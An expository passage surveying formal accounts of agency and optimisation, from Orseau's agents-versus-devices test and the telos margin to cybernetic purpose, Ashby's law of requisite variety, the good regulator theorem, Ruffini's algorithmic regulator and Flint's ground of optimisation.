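Orseau and colleagues tested their calculation on paths that an experimenter drew through a small grid world with walls and four coloured balloons. Each candidate agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The candidate devices responded only to their last move and to whatever was directly in front of them (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons). That makes 24 situations, with a choice of four moves in each.

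The table gives the length of each description, converted to bits. The lengths are −log₂ M_d and −log₂ M_g.

| Path | As a device | As an agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 | About 4 in a billion |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 | 99.9% |
| To the blue balloon by a long detour | 121 | 104 | 99.999% |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 29 | 66 | Below 1 in 10 million |
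| Towards one balloon, then to another | 93 | 44 | Almost 100% |
| 100 random moves | 204 | 208 | 8% |

The detour took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough. The system still counts as an agent because the blue balloon is hard to reach, and a device that responds only to its immediate surroundings would be unlikely to get there.

The result for the path that changes direction depends on which agents the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues included agents that occasionally switch goals. Without those agents, the agent description takes 133 bits instead of 44, and the path looks like it was produced by a device.

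The result for the random path reverses that of the incompressibility requirement, which gave the coin-flipping device the highest possible score. Despite the 92% probability of a device, neither description explains the path well, because both are longer than a plain list of the 100 moves, which takes 200 bits. The calculation has no third category for behaviour that neither stance compresses.

### A goal for every behaviour

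The experiment had only four candidate goals. If an observer may attribute any goal and any beliefs to a system, every deterministic system counts as an optimal agent. McGregor, timorl and Virgo prove this in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) for agents that try to maximise the probability of succeeding at least once. For any deterministic policy, the observer can suppose that the system believes it will lose all chance of success unless it does exactly what the policy prescribes. That policy is then the only optimal one. A falling stone, for example, would be an agent that believes it can succeed only if it falls ½gt² metres in t seconds.

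McGregor and colleagues describe this as a kind of no-go theorem, because being optimal for some goal gives behaviour no special features by which an observer could recognise an agent. *Agents and Devices* can still reject the stone as an agent, since the supposed goal contains the whole formula for the stone's fall and so takes longer to state than the formula. But the theorem shows that this rejection depends entirely on the preference for short goals. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework gives no way to judge which attributions are better or more natural.

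*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) gives a test for whether a system can be interpreted as solving a POMDP, a decision problem in which the decision-maker observes only part of the situation. A system passes if its internal states can consistently represent beliefs about such a problem and it acts optimally given those beliefs and a goal. The test does not compare predictions. It uses more information than behaviour alone, but a system can still have several consistent interpretations.

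### The telos margin

A system can have a short goal without being an agent. The forum post *Goals and short descriptions* treats a simple reward function as a sign of goal-directedness. Its example is a system trained to leave a maze, where the reward function only has to recognise the exit and works equally well in a larger maze. But a device that always moves left also has a short goal, which is to move left.

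*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, another forum post, therefore measures the difference between two lengths. The behaviour complexity of a system is the length of the shortest program that turns its inputs and memory into its actions. Its utility complexity is the length of the simplest utility function for which those actions are optimal, plus the number of bits needed to pick out this behaviour from all the others that would be equally optimal. The system's telos, from the Greek for purpose, is

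telos = behaviour complexity + C − utility complexity.

The constant C is the extra description length needed to rewrite any behaviour as a utility function that rewards only that behaviour. The telos is zero under such a contrived function, so a positive telos requires a simpler goal than "act the way this system acts".

Counting the extra bits needed to pick out the behaviour also prevents a trivial utility function from making any system qualify as an agent. A utility function that scores every history zero is extremely short, but every behaviour is optimal for it, so specifying which one occurred takes nearly the full behaviour complexity.

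A pocket calculator has almost no telos, because describing its only plausible goal, to give the right answer to each calculation, takes as long as describing what it does. The device that always moves left scores close to zero for the same reason. The post's example of the other extreme is an imaginary AI that turns everything it can into paperclips. The post places humans in between, since evolution gave them a collection of separate habits and drives that no simple goal summarises.

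A commenter objected that some systems have no utility function at all. His example always moves from state A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, so it seems to prefer each state to the one before, in a circle. The post's author replied that a utility function can score whole histories instead of single states, so it can reward histories that follow the cycle. This is correct, but such a function is again contrived, so the system has hardly any telos.

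### A device may contain a planner

The claim that the paperclip AI has an enormous behaviour complexity is harder to defend. The post infers this from the AI's ability to respond to whatever obstacles it meets, but a short program can respond to many different obstacles if it searches for solutions. For example, a short program can produce AlphaZero's play, however long the program takes to run.

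The same point applies to any planner that a computer can run. If π is the policy that the planner produces for the goal u, then

K(π) ≤ K(u) + K(planner) + c.

The planner and the goal together are a program for the behaviour, so the behaviour complexity is at most the length of the goal plus the length of the planner and a constant. In the example of the ten trips, the 158 bits that describe the destination and the planner also describe a device. The goal description was shorter than the device descriptions only because the comparison left out devices that contain planners.

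Orseau and colleagues recognise this problem. If the set of devices includes all programs, it includes an interpreter that can run any agent, so describing an agent as a device never takes more than the length of its goal plus the length of that interpreter. They suggest a prior that also penalises devices for long running times, so that a device that searches for its next move is penalised for the time the search takes.

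But their calculation leaves out the length of an agent's planner, so almost everything might look like an agent under this prior. As a correction, they propose counting the length of each goal twice, which would give an 8-bit goal a weight of 2^−16 instead of 2^−8. They offer the doubling as an example and do not derive it, although it may determine whether a borderline system counts as an agent.

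If we count the planner's length instead, the observer has to decide how long the planner is. If the planner for the ten trips took 1,000 bits rather than 150, the system would need 26 trips instead of four before the goal description became shorter than the list. For an observer whose programming language had a built-in command for finding shortest routes, one trip would be enough.

The inequality does not formally apply to the telos margin, because the margin assumes an ideal planner that no computer can run. That planner predicts its environment by Solomonoff induction, which weighs every computable hypothesis by the length of its program. This makes the measure very demanding, because the system's actions must be optimal by the planner's standard. If a real system makes a mistake, the utility function has to reward that mistake.

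Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a measure that charges for computation. She gives a policy π a score of at least g if there are a utility function U and prior beliefs ζ such that every policy π′ that expects to do at least as well as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ) + g.

Here C combines the length of a program with penalties for the computing time and memory it needs, and D(ζ) measures how far the beliefs depart from a standard prior that favours simple environments. A high score means the goal is easy to state and check but hard to achieve. For example, a short program can quickly recognise checkmate, but playing well takes either a long search or a long list of good moves. If U only rewards copying π, then U is about as complex as π and g is close to zero.

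Kosoy later found that the definition also works with plain Kolmogorov complexity, because her standard prior is itself incomputable. In this version, only an incomputable policy could have an infinite score.

### Bad planners

Kosoy's measure gives a low score to a system that pursues its goal badly, because some simple policy will do just as well. The forum post *Goal-directedness* argues that this is a mistake, since having a goal should be mostly independent of being good at reaching it. A wasp that flies into a trap baited with sugar water presumably wants the sugar, but an observer who looks for the best combination of simplicity and accuracy will conclude that it wanted to end up in the trap.

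The error rate ε in *Agents and Devices* only partly solves this problem. It allows for random mistakes, as in the long detour to the blue balloon. The wasp's mistake is systematic, because every wasp that follows the smell ends up in the same place. Assuming a wrong goal, or a device that flies towards sugar, predicts such behaviour better than assuming the right goal with a high error rate.

Another approach compares a system only with others that have the same limitations. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) illustrates this with an absent-minded driver on a motorway with endless identical exits. The driver wants to leave at the second exit but cannot remember whether any have gone by. A driver who always turns off leaves at the first exit, and one who always continues never leaves. If the driver turns off with probability p at each exit, the probability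 of success is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. Flipping a coin at every exit is therefore the best policy for a driver without memory, and it succeeds one time in four.

This driver's behaviour looks exactly like a coin-flipping device's. An observer who assumed the driver could plan without limits would expect it to count exits and find no sign of the goal. To make the right comparison, the observer must know the driver's limitations, which the record of turns doesn't show.

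### What the system would have done

Kenton and colleagues also argue, against *Agents and Devices*, that some behaviour is too short to compress. Someone who decides once whether to take an umbrella has produced a single bit of behaviour, and no description of their goal can be shorter than that.

Their other objection is that the calculation uses only what the system actually did. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water, so it might count as an agent with that goal. A defender can reply that "stay still" describes the rock more briefly than any goal with a planner, but this reply doesn't work for a machine that plays back recorded moves. If someone copied the moves from the ten trips into such a machine, its record would be the same as the original system's, and the goal description would save the same 242 bits over the list.

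Moving a wall would show the difference, because the original system would find a new route while the machine would run into the wall. An observer could add the result to the record and repeat the calculation, but only after someone had moved the wall. Kenton and colleagues build this kind of test into their definition, under which a system is an agent only if it would change its policy when the consequences of its actions changed.

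## What did cybernetics count as purposeful, and what must a regulator know?

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) used course correction to explain how a machine can have a purpose. A torpedo that hits a ship sailing in a straight line may have steered towards it, or somebody may just have aimed it well. An observer could find out by having the ship turn and checking whether the torpedo changes course to follow. Moving a wall similarly distinguishes a system that plans its route from a machine that plays back recorded moves. The paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Later researchers asked how many different responses a regulator needs to hold a quantity steady, and how much it must know about the disturbances it faces.

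### Purpose as the correction of error

According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of an unsuccessful wartime project. Wiener and Bigelow were trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the actual state of affairs and an intended one. With Rosenblueth, a physiologist, they applied the same analysis to machines, animals and people.

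"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defines behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, and classifies it without looking inside the object. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where the goal is a final condition in which the object has a definite relation in space or time to something else. A clock's behaviour isn't purposeful in this sense, even though somebody designed the clock for a purpose, because its hands don't move towards any final condition.

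Purposeful behaviour involves negative feedback if the object's distance from its goal controls what it does next, so that it corrects its errors. Rosenblueth and colleagues call only this kind of behaviour "teleological".

| Class of behaviour | What distinguishes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | The object doesn't supply the energy | A thrown object |
| Active but random | There is no goal | A roulette wheel |
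| Purposeful without feedback | Nothing corrects the movement once it has started | A snake striking at a frog |
| Purposeful with feedback, not predictive | The object follows the goal's present position | An amoeba following a source |
| Purposeful with feedback, predictive | The object heads for the goal's future position | A cat chasing a mouse |

Prediction comes in different orders. The cat predicts only the path of the mouse, but someone who throws a stone at a moving target must predict the paths of both the target and the stone. The chess program belongs in the last row of the table because it searches.

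Rosenblueth and colleagues also explain how purposeful behaviour can fail. A machine that steers towards a moving light may turn too far, overcorrect and swing back and forth in growing arcs until it misses. They compare this to the shaking of patients with damage to the cerebellum, which gets worse as they bring a glass of water to the mouth. They suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movements.

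Purpose of this kind is compatible with determinism. The torpedo steers in response to its present error, which exists before the correction, so explaining the steering by its purpose doesn't require a future event, such as the impact, to cause it. Philosophers had come to distrust explanations by purpose because they seemed to require such a cause.

### Torpedoes, toy cars and marbles

This definition makes torpedoes and thermostats purposeful, which is an obvious objection to it. Rosenblueth and colleagues intended that result at least for torpedoes, their own example of an intrinsically purposeful machine. A thermostat fits the definition equally well, because the difference between the room's temperature and 20 °C controls the heater.

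In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) objected to nearly everything in the paper, according to Rosenblueth and Wiener. In their reply, they imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical controls were steering instead of a human driver. A critic can answer that only the driver means to kill the man. This matters for deciding whom to blame, but much less for predicting the car, which will turn into a side street if the man does in either case.

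Taylor's complaint about vague terms is harder to answer. The 1943 paper describes a goal as a "definite correlation" with another object but never defines correlation, and Taylor points out that the word ordinarily means only that two things are mutually related. On that loose reading, a wind-up toy car that runs across the floor until it hits the wall behaves purposefully, because it ends up in a definite relation to the wall. Requiring feedback excludes the car, because moving the wall would not change its course.

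If feedback were enough, however, a marble in a bowl would count as purposeful, because it rolls back towards the centre when someone pushes it away, and rolls back harder the further they push it. The 1943 classification excludes the marble only because the energy comes from the push, which makes its behaviour passive. This condition has the odd result that whether a thermostat is purposeful depends on where the observer draws its boundary. A thermostat without its heater only controls energy that comes from outside, like the soaring bird that Rosenblueth and colleagues give as an example of passive behaviour, but a thermostat taken together with a heater and a tank of oil supplies its own energy.

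### The law of requisite variety

A regulator that detects every error may still have too few responses to correct them all. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated this as a law in the 1950s.

Let D be a disturbance, R the regulator's response and Z the outcome. Suppose that, for any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. An observer who knows the response can then work out the disturbance from the outcome and the outcome from the disturbance. The two are therefore equally uncertain given the response:

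H(Z | R) = H(D | R).

If the response is a function of the disturbance, the disturbance and the response together have the same entropy as the disturbance alone. Subtracting the entropy of the response gives H(D | R) = H(D) − H(R). Since knowing the response can't make the outcome more uncertain on average, H(Z) is at least H(Z | R), and so

H(Z) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

For example, suppose a dial has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7. In each round, a disturbance turns the dial forward from 0 by zero to seven places, all equally likely, so the disturbance has an entropy of 3 bits. The regulator sees the disturbance and turns the dial back. If it has only four responses, their entropy is at most 2 bits, so at least 1 bit of uncertainty remains in the outcome. A regulator that can turn the dial back by 0, 2, 4 or 6 places reaches this limit, because it can always bring the dial to 0 or 1, and each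 occurs half the time.

Keeping the dial at 0 every time takes all eight responses, or 3 bits per round. If the disturbances are independent, the responses over a thousand rounds contain 3,000 bits and look random to anyone who can't see the disturbances. Someone who can see them needs only the short rule of turning the dial back as far as it went forward. This combination of irregular actions and a constant outcome is relevant to Kapelko's paradox about the predictable optimiser.

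Random responses alone don't help a regulator. If it spins the dial without observing the disturbance, its responses still have an entropy of 3 bits, but so does the outcome. In general, H(Z) ≥ H(D) − I(D; R), where I(D; R) is the information that the response carries about the disturbance. This information equals H(R) only if the response is a function of the disturbance. The coin-flipping device's actions vary widely, but they could cancel a disturbance only by luck.

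The law doesn't apply if something other than the regulator absorbs the disturbances. The thermostat has only two responses, so each decision carries at most 1 bit, while the weather can vary in countless ways. It can still control the temperature because thick walls even out gusts and passing clouds, so many kinds of weather have nearly the same effect indoors. It can also decide again every minute, which gives it up to 60 bits an hour.

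### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem about which responses a regulator should choose. Their paper's title states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but they proved a weaker claim.

Conant and Ashby consider a system in some state S and a regulator that chooses a response R with probabilities that may depend on S. The state and the response together determine the outcome Z. The best regulators minimise the entropy of the outcome, H(Z).

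Suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes chooses a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B, and that over all states A occurs 60% of the time and B 40%. The entropy is then 0.97 bits. If the regulator produced A more often in that state, raising A's overall share to 70%, the entropy would fall to 0.88 bits. Any such mixture can be improved this way, so the best regulator always produces the same outcome in a given state. It might still alternate between responses that have the same effect, but this would add complexity for no benefit.

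*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* explains the theorem's conclusion that a regulator with the lowest possible entropy and no unnecessary complexity must be a deterministic function of the system's state. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* presents the mathematics, which is short, for readers who know only the basics of entropy and conditional probability.

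This function is a "model" only in a weak sense. Suppose that shutting a valve brings the pressure in a pipe to zero, whatever the pump is doing. A regulator that always keeps the valve shut achieves an entropy of zero and responds to every state of the pump in the same way. It satisfies the theorem, but nobody could learn anything about the pump by examining the regulator. The theorem also does not depend on which outcome the regulator produces, so by its standard a heater that holds a room at exactly 50 °C is as good as one that holds it at 20 °C.

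The proof assumes that the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state. A model is least useful in that situation, because a regulator that observes everything relevant doesn't need to remember or predict. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that the original result doesn't cover regulators with only partial information.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks without any apparent model. They keep part of the original intuition by arguing that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having a model of its environment. On this view, the model is part of the observer's interpretation and need not be a separate part of the machine.

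### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a stricter result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved in the mid-1970s. Under certain conditions, a controller can cancel a class of disturbances perfectly only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them.

If a room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the outside air, keeping it at 20 °C when it is 0 °C outside takes 2,000 watts. A simple controller might make the heater supply 500 watts for every degree the room is below 20 °C. The room then settles at about 16.7 °C, where the heater supplies 1,667 watts, as much as the room loses. It can't reach 20 °C, because the error would be zero there and the heater would switch off.

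An integrator solves this problem by adding up the error over time and setting the heater's power in proportion to the total. While the room is too cold, the power keeps rising. Once the room is at 20 °C, the error is zero and the total stops changing, so the heater goes on supplying 2,000 watts. If the outside temperature falls to −10 °C, the total rises until the heater supplies 3,000 watts.

The integrator is a model of the disturbance in the sense that it can generate the same signal. The disturbance is a constant whose value the controller doesn't know in advance, and an integrator with no input can hold any constant value. For a disturbance that rises and falls smoothly once a day, the controller would need an oscillator with a 24-hour period.

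An engineer could avoid the integrator by programming the heater to supply 2,000 watts plus 500 watts per degree of error. This eliminates the error when it is 0 °C outside, but not at any other outside temperature or if someone opens a window. The regulator needs an internal model because it must cancel every disturbance in the class, even if the room differs slightly from the engineer's description.

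The principle is strongest for systems whose laws don't change over time and are linear, meaning that doubling an input doubles its effect. Versions for nonlinear systems need further conditions. The principle also applies only when regulation is perfect, and a thermostat that switches its heater on and off lets the temperature swing around the target indefinitely. It therefore doesn't show that an ordinary thermostat contains a model. The principle concerns only the process behind the disturbances, and the controller in the example contains no description of the room.

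### Agents that can pursue many goals

In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent can pursue many different goals, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct the probabilities with which actions change the environment. The reconstruction becomes more accurate as the goals involve more steps and the agent achieves them more reliably.

The proof works by giving the agent choices. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability p. An observer tells the agent to press the button 100 times and choose one of two goals, either that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. The agent must show by its first action which goal it has chosen. If p is 0.3, a competent agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 29 and "at most k" from 30 onwards. The observer can therefore infer that p is about 0.3 from the value of k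 at which the agent switches, without looking inside the agent.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If k is 29, there is a 46% chance that the door opens at most 29 times and a 54% chance that it opens more often. An agent that always achieves at least nine tenths of the best possible probability of success can't choose the worse option, because 46% is less than nine tenths of 54%, which is 48.6%.

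The theorem makes strong assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent observes them fully, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. It must also perform nearly as well as possible on every goal in a large family, including goals with many successive steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that only has to achieve immediate goals need not contain a model of this kind.

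A thermostat has one goal and falls outside the theorem. For an agent that meets the conditions, "contains" means only that someone could recover the probabilities from its policy. The agent need not store a separate table of probabilities or consult one when it plans.

### Regulation as compression

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, tries to link regulation to models without assuming linearity, perfect regulation or any particular probabilities for the disturbances. He measures regulation by how much simpler it makes the regulated signal.

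In his setup, a world W and a regulator R are deterministic programs that exchange signals for N steps. The world produces an output of N bits, which might be a series of temperature readings. Let x be the output when the regulator is on and y the output when a null regulator, which sends only zeros, takes its place. The gap is

Δ = K(y) − K(x),

and R is a good algorithmic regulator if Δ is positive. For example, suppose that a room's temperature fluctuates at random around its average, with independent readings that follow a bell curve. A regulator that halves the size of the fluctuations saves about 1 bit per reading, so Δ is about 1,000 bits after a thousand readings. Since nobody can compute K exactly, Ruffini suggests running both outputs through the same compression software and comparing the lengths.

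He defines a model as shared information. If K(W, R) is the complexity of the two programs together, then

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R)

is the number of bits saved by describing them together. The regulator contains a model of the world, in this sense, if M(W:R) is greater than zero.

The theorem concerns an observer who sees x and asks which pair of programs produced it. Before seeing x, the observer gives every program of length ℓ a probability of 2^−ℓ, as Orseau and colleagues do for devices. Ruffini proves that for any particular pair

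P(W, R | x) ≤ C · 2^(M(W:R) − Δ),

where C is a constant. The proof has two steps. By the standard theory, the probability of the pair given x is about 2^(K(x) − K(W, R)). And the world must be at least about as complex as y, because it produces y without help from the regulator. Replacing K(W) with K(y) in the formula for K(W, R) gives the result.

A particular explanation becomes half as likely for each bit by which the shared information falls short of the gap. If Δ is 50 bits and the pair shares 10, the explanation's probability is at most C times 2^−40, where 2^−40 is about one in a trillion. Ruffini concludes that a regulator that greatly simplifies a signal very probably carries information about the world.

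### A regulator that only flips a switch

Suppose a regulator acts only as a switch. The world contains a random string z of 1,000 bits, and it outputs a thousand zeros if the regulator's first signal is a 1 and z otherwise. Turning on a regulator that always sends 1s reduces the output's complexity from about 1,000 bits to almost nothing, yet the regulator's program is a few bits long and contains no information about z.

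Ruffini gives a similar example to show that a large simplification is possible with almost no shared information. In his version, the world falls silent if the regulator's first signals are all 0s, so the null regulator would silence it too, leaving no gap. The example works if the switch responds to a 1 instead. He considers such cases possible but very unlikely, because he infers from the theorem that the total probability of all pairs with M(W:R) ≤ Δ − k is at most a constant times 2^−k. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2026), the version published in the journal *Entropy*, keeps this claim.

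The claim doesn't follow, because a limit on the probability of each pair barely limits their total probability if there are enough pairs. There is a different switch for every string z. Of the 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits, at least half have a complexity of 999 bits or more. A switch and its regulator take about 1,000 bits to describe, plus some fixed number c for the instructions, so each pair has a probability of about 2^−(1000 + c). Together, 2^999 such pairs have a probability of about 2^−(c + 1).

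This total may be small, but it stays the same however long the strings are. Ruffini's limit for the same pairs is about 2^−1000 for strings of 1,000 bits and keeps shrinking as the strings get longer. The claim about the total is therefore false, although the theorem about single pairs is true.

The theorem also gives less support to shared information than its formula suggests. Ruffini mentions a slightly sharper version with an extra factor of 2^−K(R), which he drops for simplicity. A regulator can't share more information than it contains, so M(W:R) is at most about K(R), and the dropped factor cancels any advantage from sharing. For example, compare the switch with a regulator that stores a full copy of z and uses it to cancel z bit by bit. The switch shares almost no information with its world, while the regulator with the copy shares about 1,000 bits. Each regulator and its world together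 take about 1,000 bits to describe, because the copy of z adds nothing to a joint description that already includes z. The observer therefore gives both pairs about the same probability. Shared information only makes a pair more likely than other pairs whose worlds and regulators take just as many bits to describe separately.

Ruffini's conclusion does hold for worlds that work like the dial in Ashby's law. Suppose that the world combines z with the regulator's string of responses u, flipping each bit of z for which the regulator sends a 1. With the null regulator, the output y is z itself. Anyone who has u and the regulated output x can recover y by flipping the same bits back, so K(y | u) is at most K(x) plus a constant. The number of bits that u saves in describing y is then

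K(y) − K(y | u) ≥ K(y) − K(x) − c = Δ − c.

For every such pair, the responses must share at least about Δ bits with the disturbances. This is certain and doesn't require probabilities over programs, because no response can silence the world. An observer therefore needs to know something about how the world reacts to the regulator to infer a model from successful regulation.

Ruffini also argues that a regulator with a positive gap behaves as if it were an agent with a model, an objective and a planner. He acknowledges that the planner requirement is trivial, because any deterministic regulator has a policy. The objective is to make the output as simple as possible, which is a poor description of most goals. A room stuck at 50 °C produces readings as simple as those of a room at 20 °C, and a device that cuts the thermometer's wire may produce simpler output than any thermostat.

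### A whole that overrides its parts

Regulators reduce their current error. Many actions that people take as signs of agency increase error for a while, as when a chess player gives up a queen to force checkmate. Watson (2024), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, bases a modest notion of agency on this kind of delayed gratification. He asks how a system can be more of an agent than its parts, without strictly defining agency, and measures this by how well the whole resolves conflicts between the parts, which he calls frustrations.

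In an invented example, six people in two groups of three each wear a red or blue hat, and every pair prefers to match. A mismatch within a group adds 3 points to the total penalty, and a mismatch between groups adds 1. At the start, one group wears red and the other blue, so all nine pairs across the groups mismatch and the total penalty is 9.

Nobody wants to switch alone. If one person in blue changed to red, matching the three people in the other group would remove 3 points, but mismatching both members of their own group would add 6, raising the total from 9 to 12. The total would return to 9 if a second member switched, and fall to 0 if the third did too. It stays at 9 if people follow their own immediate interests, but a system that can pass through 12 reaches the best possible arrangement.

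Random shocks could also carry the six people over this barrier, since enough accidental hat changes would eventually produce six matching hats. Repeatedly shaking a box of magnets can settle them into a better arrangement in the same way. Watson's delayed gratification therefore needs to come from something other than luck. He argues that the ability can belong to the system itself, rather than to its parts or its designer, if the system acquires it through experience. The relationships between the parts change as they interact, and no reward for the whole system has to guide these changes. In the example, group members who have often changed hats together might come to switch as a unit, taking the group from 9 to 0 in one step.

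The thermostat shows no sign of this ability, because it never lets the room get colder now to get a better temperature later. The chess program gives up pieces for a later advantage, but if a programmer wrote its search and scoring rules by hand, the ability came from its design. AlphaZero is a better candidate because it learned from its own games when a sacrifice was worthwhile. However, its training rewarded it for winning, and Watson's account doesn't need such a reward.

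Watson's notion also affects prediction. An observer who knows only what each of the six people currently wants will expect the hats to stay as they are, while one who knows that the group can act together to reduce its total cost will expect them all to match.

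## When does an optimiser count as an agent?

An optimiser is a system that moves its surroundings, or its own output, towards states that rank high by some standard. A thermostat and a chess program both do this. Researchers use the word for systems that achieve improbable results, return to a target after a disturbance, or search through options internally. Some things that few people would call agents, such as a ball in a bowl or a bottle cap, are optimisers in some of these senses but not others.

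### Improbable outcomes

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky measures optimisation by how small a target a process hits. An observer ranks the N possible outcomes by the process's preferences and counts the n outcomes that are at least as good as the actual one. The optimisation power is log₂(N/n) bits, so reaching the best of 1,024 outcomes counts as 10 bits. If some outcomes are likelier than others without optimisation, the observer adds up the probabilities of those n outcomes instead of counting them.

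Suppose an unheated room would be within half a degree of 20 °C on one evening in 32. A thermostat that keeps it there for one evening exerts 5 bits of optimisation. If random legal moves would beat a certain opponent once in a million games, a chess program that wins exerts about 20 bits. The thermostat reaches the same total after four evenings, if each evening's weather is independent of the others. A commenter on the post objected that the measure depends mostly on the size of the problem and ignores how many attempts the process needed.

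The falling stone's score depends on the baseline. If lower is better and the stone is equally likely to be at any of 1,024 heights, lying on the ground scores 10 bits. If the baseline includes gravity, the stone was certain to land and the score is zero. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes this choice explicit with a default distribution, which may describe what the observer expects if nobody acts or if somebody takes a default action. The same problem affects games. One commenter inferred that draughts no longer requires any optimisation, since a program can play it perfectly and as predictably as water runs downhill. Another replied that producing a solution can still take optimisation even when the solution is known.

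The observer also needs to know the optimiser's preferences. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips counts as 30 bits of optimisation if we assume a mind wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky therefore requires the supposed goal to shorten the description of events, as Orseau and colleagues later did. A coin that always lands heads doesn't qualify, because "it always lands heads" is as short as a statement of any goal we could attribute to it.

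Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) gives a counterexample to a related definition, under which a system optimises for a goal if the goal would be achieved less well without it. By this definition, a bottle cap optimises for keeping water in the bottle, because the water would spill if the cap were missing or scrambled. A liver similarly counts as an optimiser for its owner's bank balance, because the owner would earn less without it.

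Filan later found that the definition can also fail in the other direction. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* borrows a thought experiment that philosophers use to argue that people can be responsible for an action even if they could not have done otherwise. For example, suppose a second thermostat would take over if the first failed. Removing the first would not change the room's temperature, even though the first thermostat is the one controlling it.

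### Returning to a target

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) looks at a whole physical system instead of comparing the world with and without one of its parts. An optimising system tends to move from any state in a large set, the basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way.

Flint's main example is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with an estimate x of 1 and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero at the answer. If someone changes the estimate to 3 while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. But the program recovers only if the new estimate is within its basin of attraction, the set of estimates that lead to 1.414. With Flint's settings, an estimate of −1 leads to −1.414, and an estimate of 100 makes later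 estimates grow without limit.

Billiard balls come to rest, but moving one changes where they all stop, so they have no target. A nudged satellite doesn't return to its old orbit. The bottle cap doesn't meet the definition because its target states, with all the water inside, are the same as its starting states. If one molecule gets out, nothing brings it back.

Flint accepts that a ball in a bowl counts as an optimiser, and he regards optimisation as a matter of degree. A barrier can stop the ball halfway down, but a robot trying to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over. *Defining optimization* also treats such simple systems as boring cases of optimisation. A falling stone is another weak case, because it reaches the ground from any height but lands somewhere else if the wind pushes it.

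A thermostat and its room form a stronger optimising system than a ball in a bowl, since the temperature recovers after someone opens a window. A chess program, its board and a weaker opponent do too, because the program can still reach checkmate from many positions if someone moves a piece. Flint calls such systems retargetable if a tiny physical change gives them a new target. Turning the thermostat's dial changes its target temperature, and reversing the sign of the chess program's scores would make it try to lose. No comparably small change would make the ball settle in a different part of the bowl.

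Flint's definition doesn't divide the system into an agent and its surroundings. A tree grows towards its full size even after someone cuts it off at the trunk, but no part of it optimises the rest. Flint therefore thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver is an optimiser. Kenton and colleagues object that this leaves open which part of an optimising system is the agent. Retargetability doesn't obviously help identify the agent, because changing almost any part of a system changes the outcome.

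The definition also requires a process that unfolds over time. A program that finds a square root by solving for the lowest error in one step gives the same answer as one that repeatedly refines an estimate, but it has no sequence of estimates to disturb.

### Where the disorder goes

Optimisation in Flint's sense takes many starting states to a few final ones. But the basic laws of physics are reversible and never turn two different states of the world into the same one, so any disorder removed from one part of the world must go somewhere else. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Daniel C uses this constraint to distinguish three types of optimisation.

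Suppose that an agent wants to turn off 1,000 switches, each of which is on or off at random. Their entropy is 1,000 bits, and the agent can remove it in these ways:

- Waste heat: the agent forces every switch off and releases heat, which raises the entropy of the surroundings by at least 1,000 bits.
- Measurement: the agent records the positions in blank memory and then turns the switches off. The entropy moves from the switches to the memory.
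- Existing information: the agent already has a correct list of the positions and uses it to flip only the switches that are on. No other entropy has to increase, because the list and the switches together had only 1,000 bits to begin with.

Friction gradually turns the motion of a ball rolling in a bowl into waste heat. Without friction, the ball would roll back and forth forever.

Ordinary entropy depends on an observer's probabilities, but the amount of free space in an agent's memory doesn't depend on what anyone else believes. Algorithmic thermodynamics, which Daniel C has been working on with Aram Ebtekar, therefore uses the Kolmogorov complexity of the actual state. If the switches alternate between on and off, a short program can reproduce their positions, so the agent needs very little memory to record them. The number of bits that the agent's own state saves in describing the switches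 measures what it already knows about them. Ruffini measures a regulator's model of the world in the same way.

An agent's capacity to optimise is therefore a property of its physical state, though it also depends, usually only slightly, on the choice of computer. But nobody can compute that capacity in general, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. The three types also apply to any physical process that reduces entropy somewhere, whether or not it has a goal.

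### Searching through options

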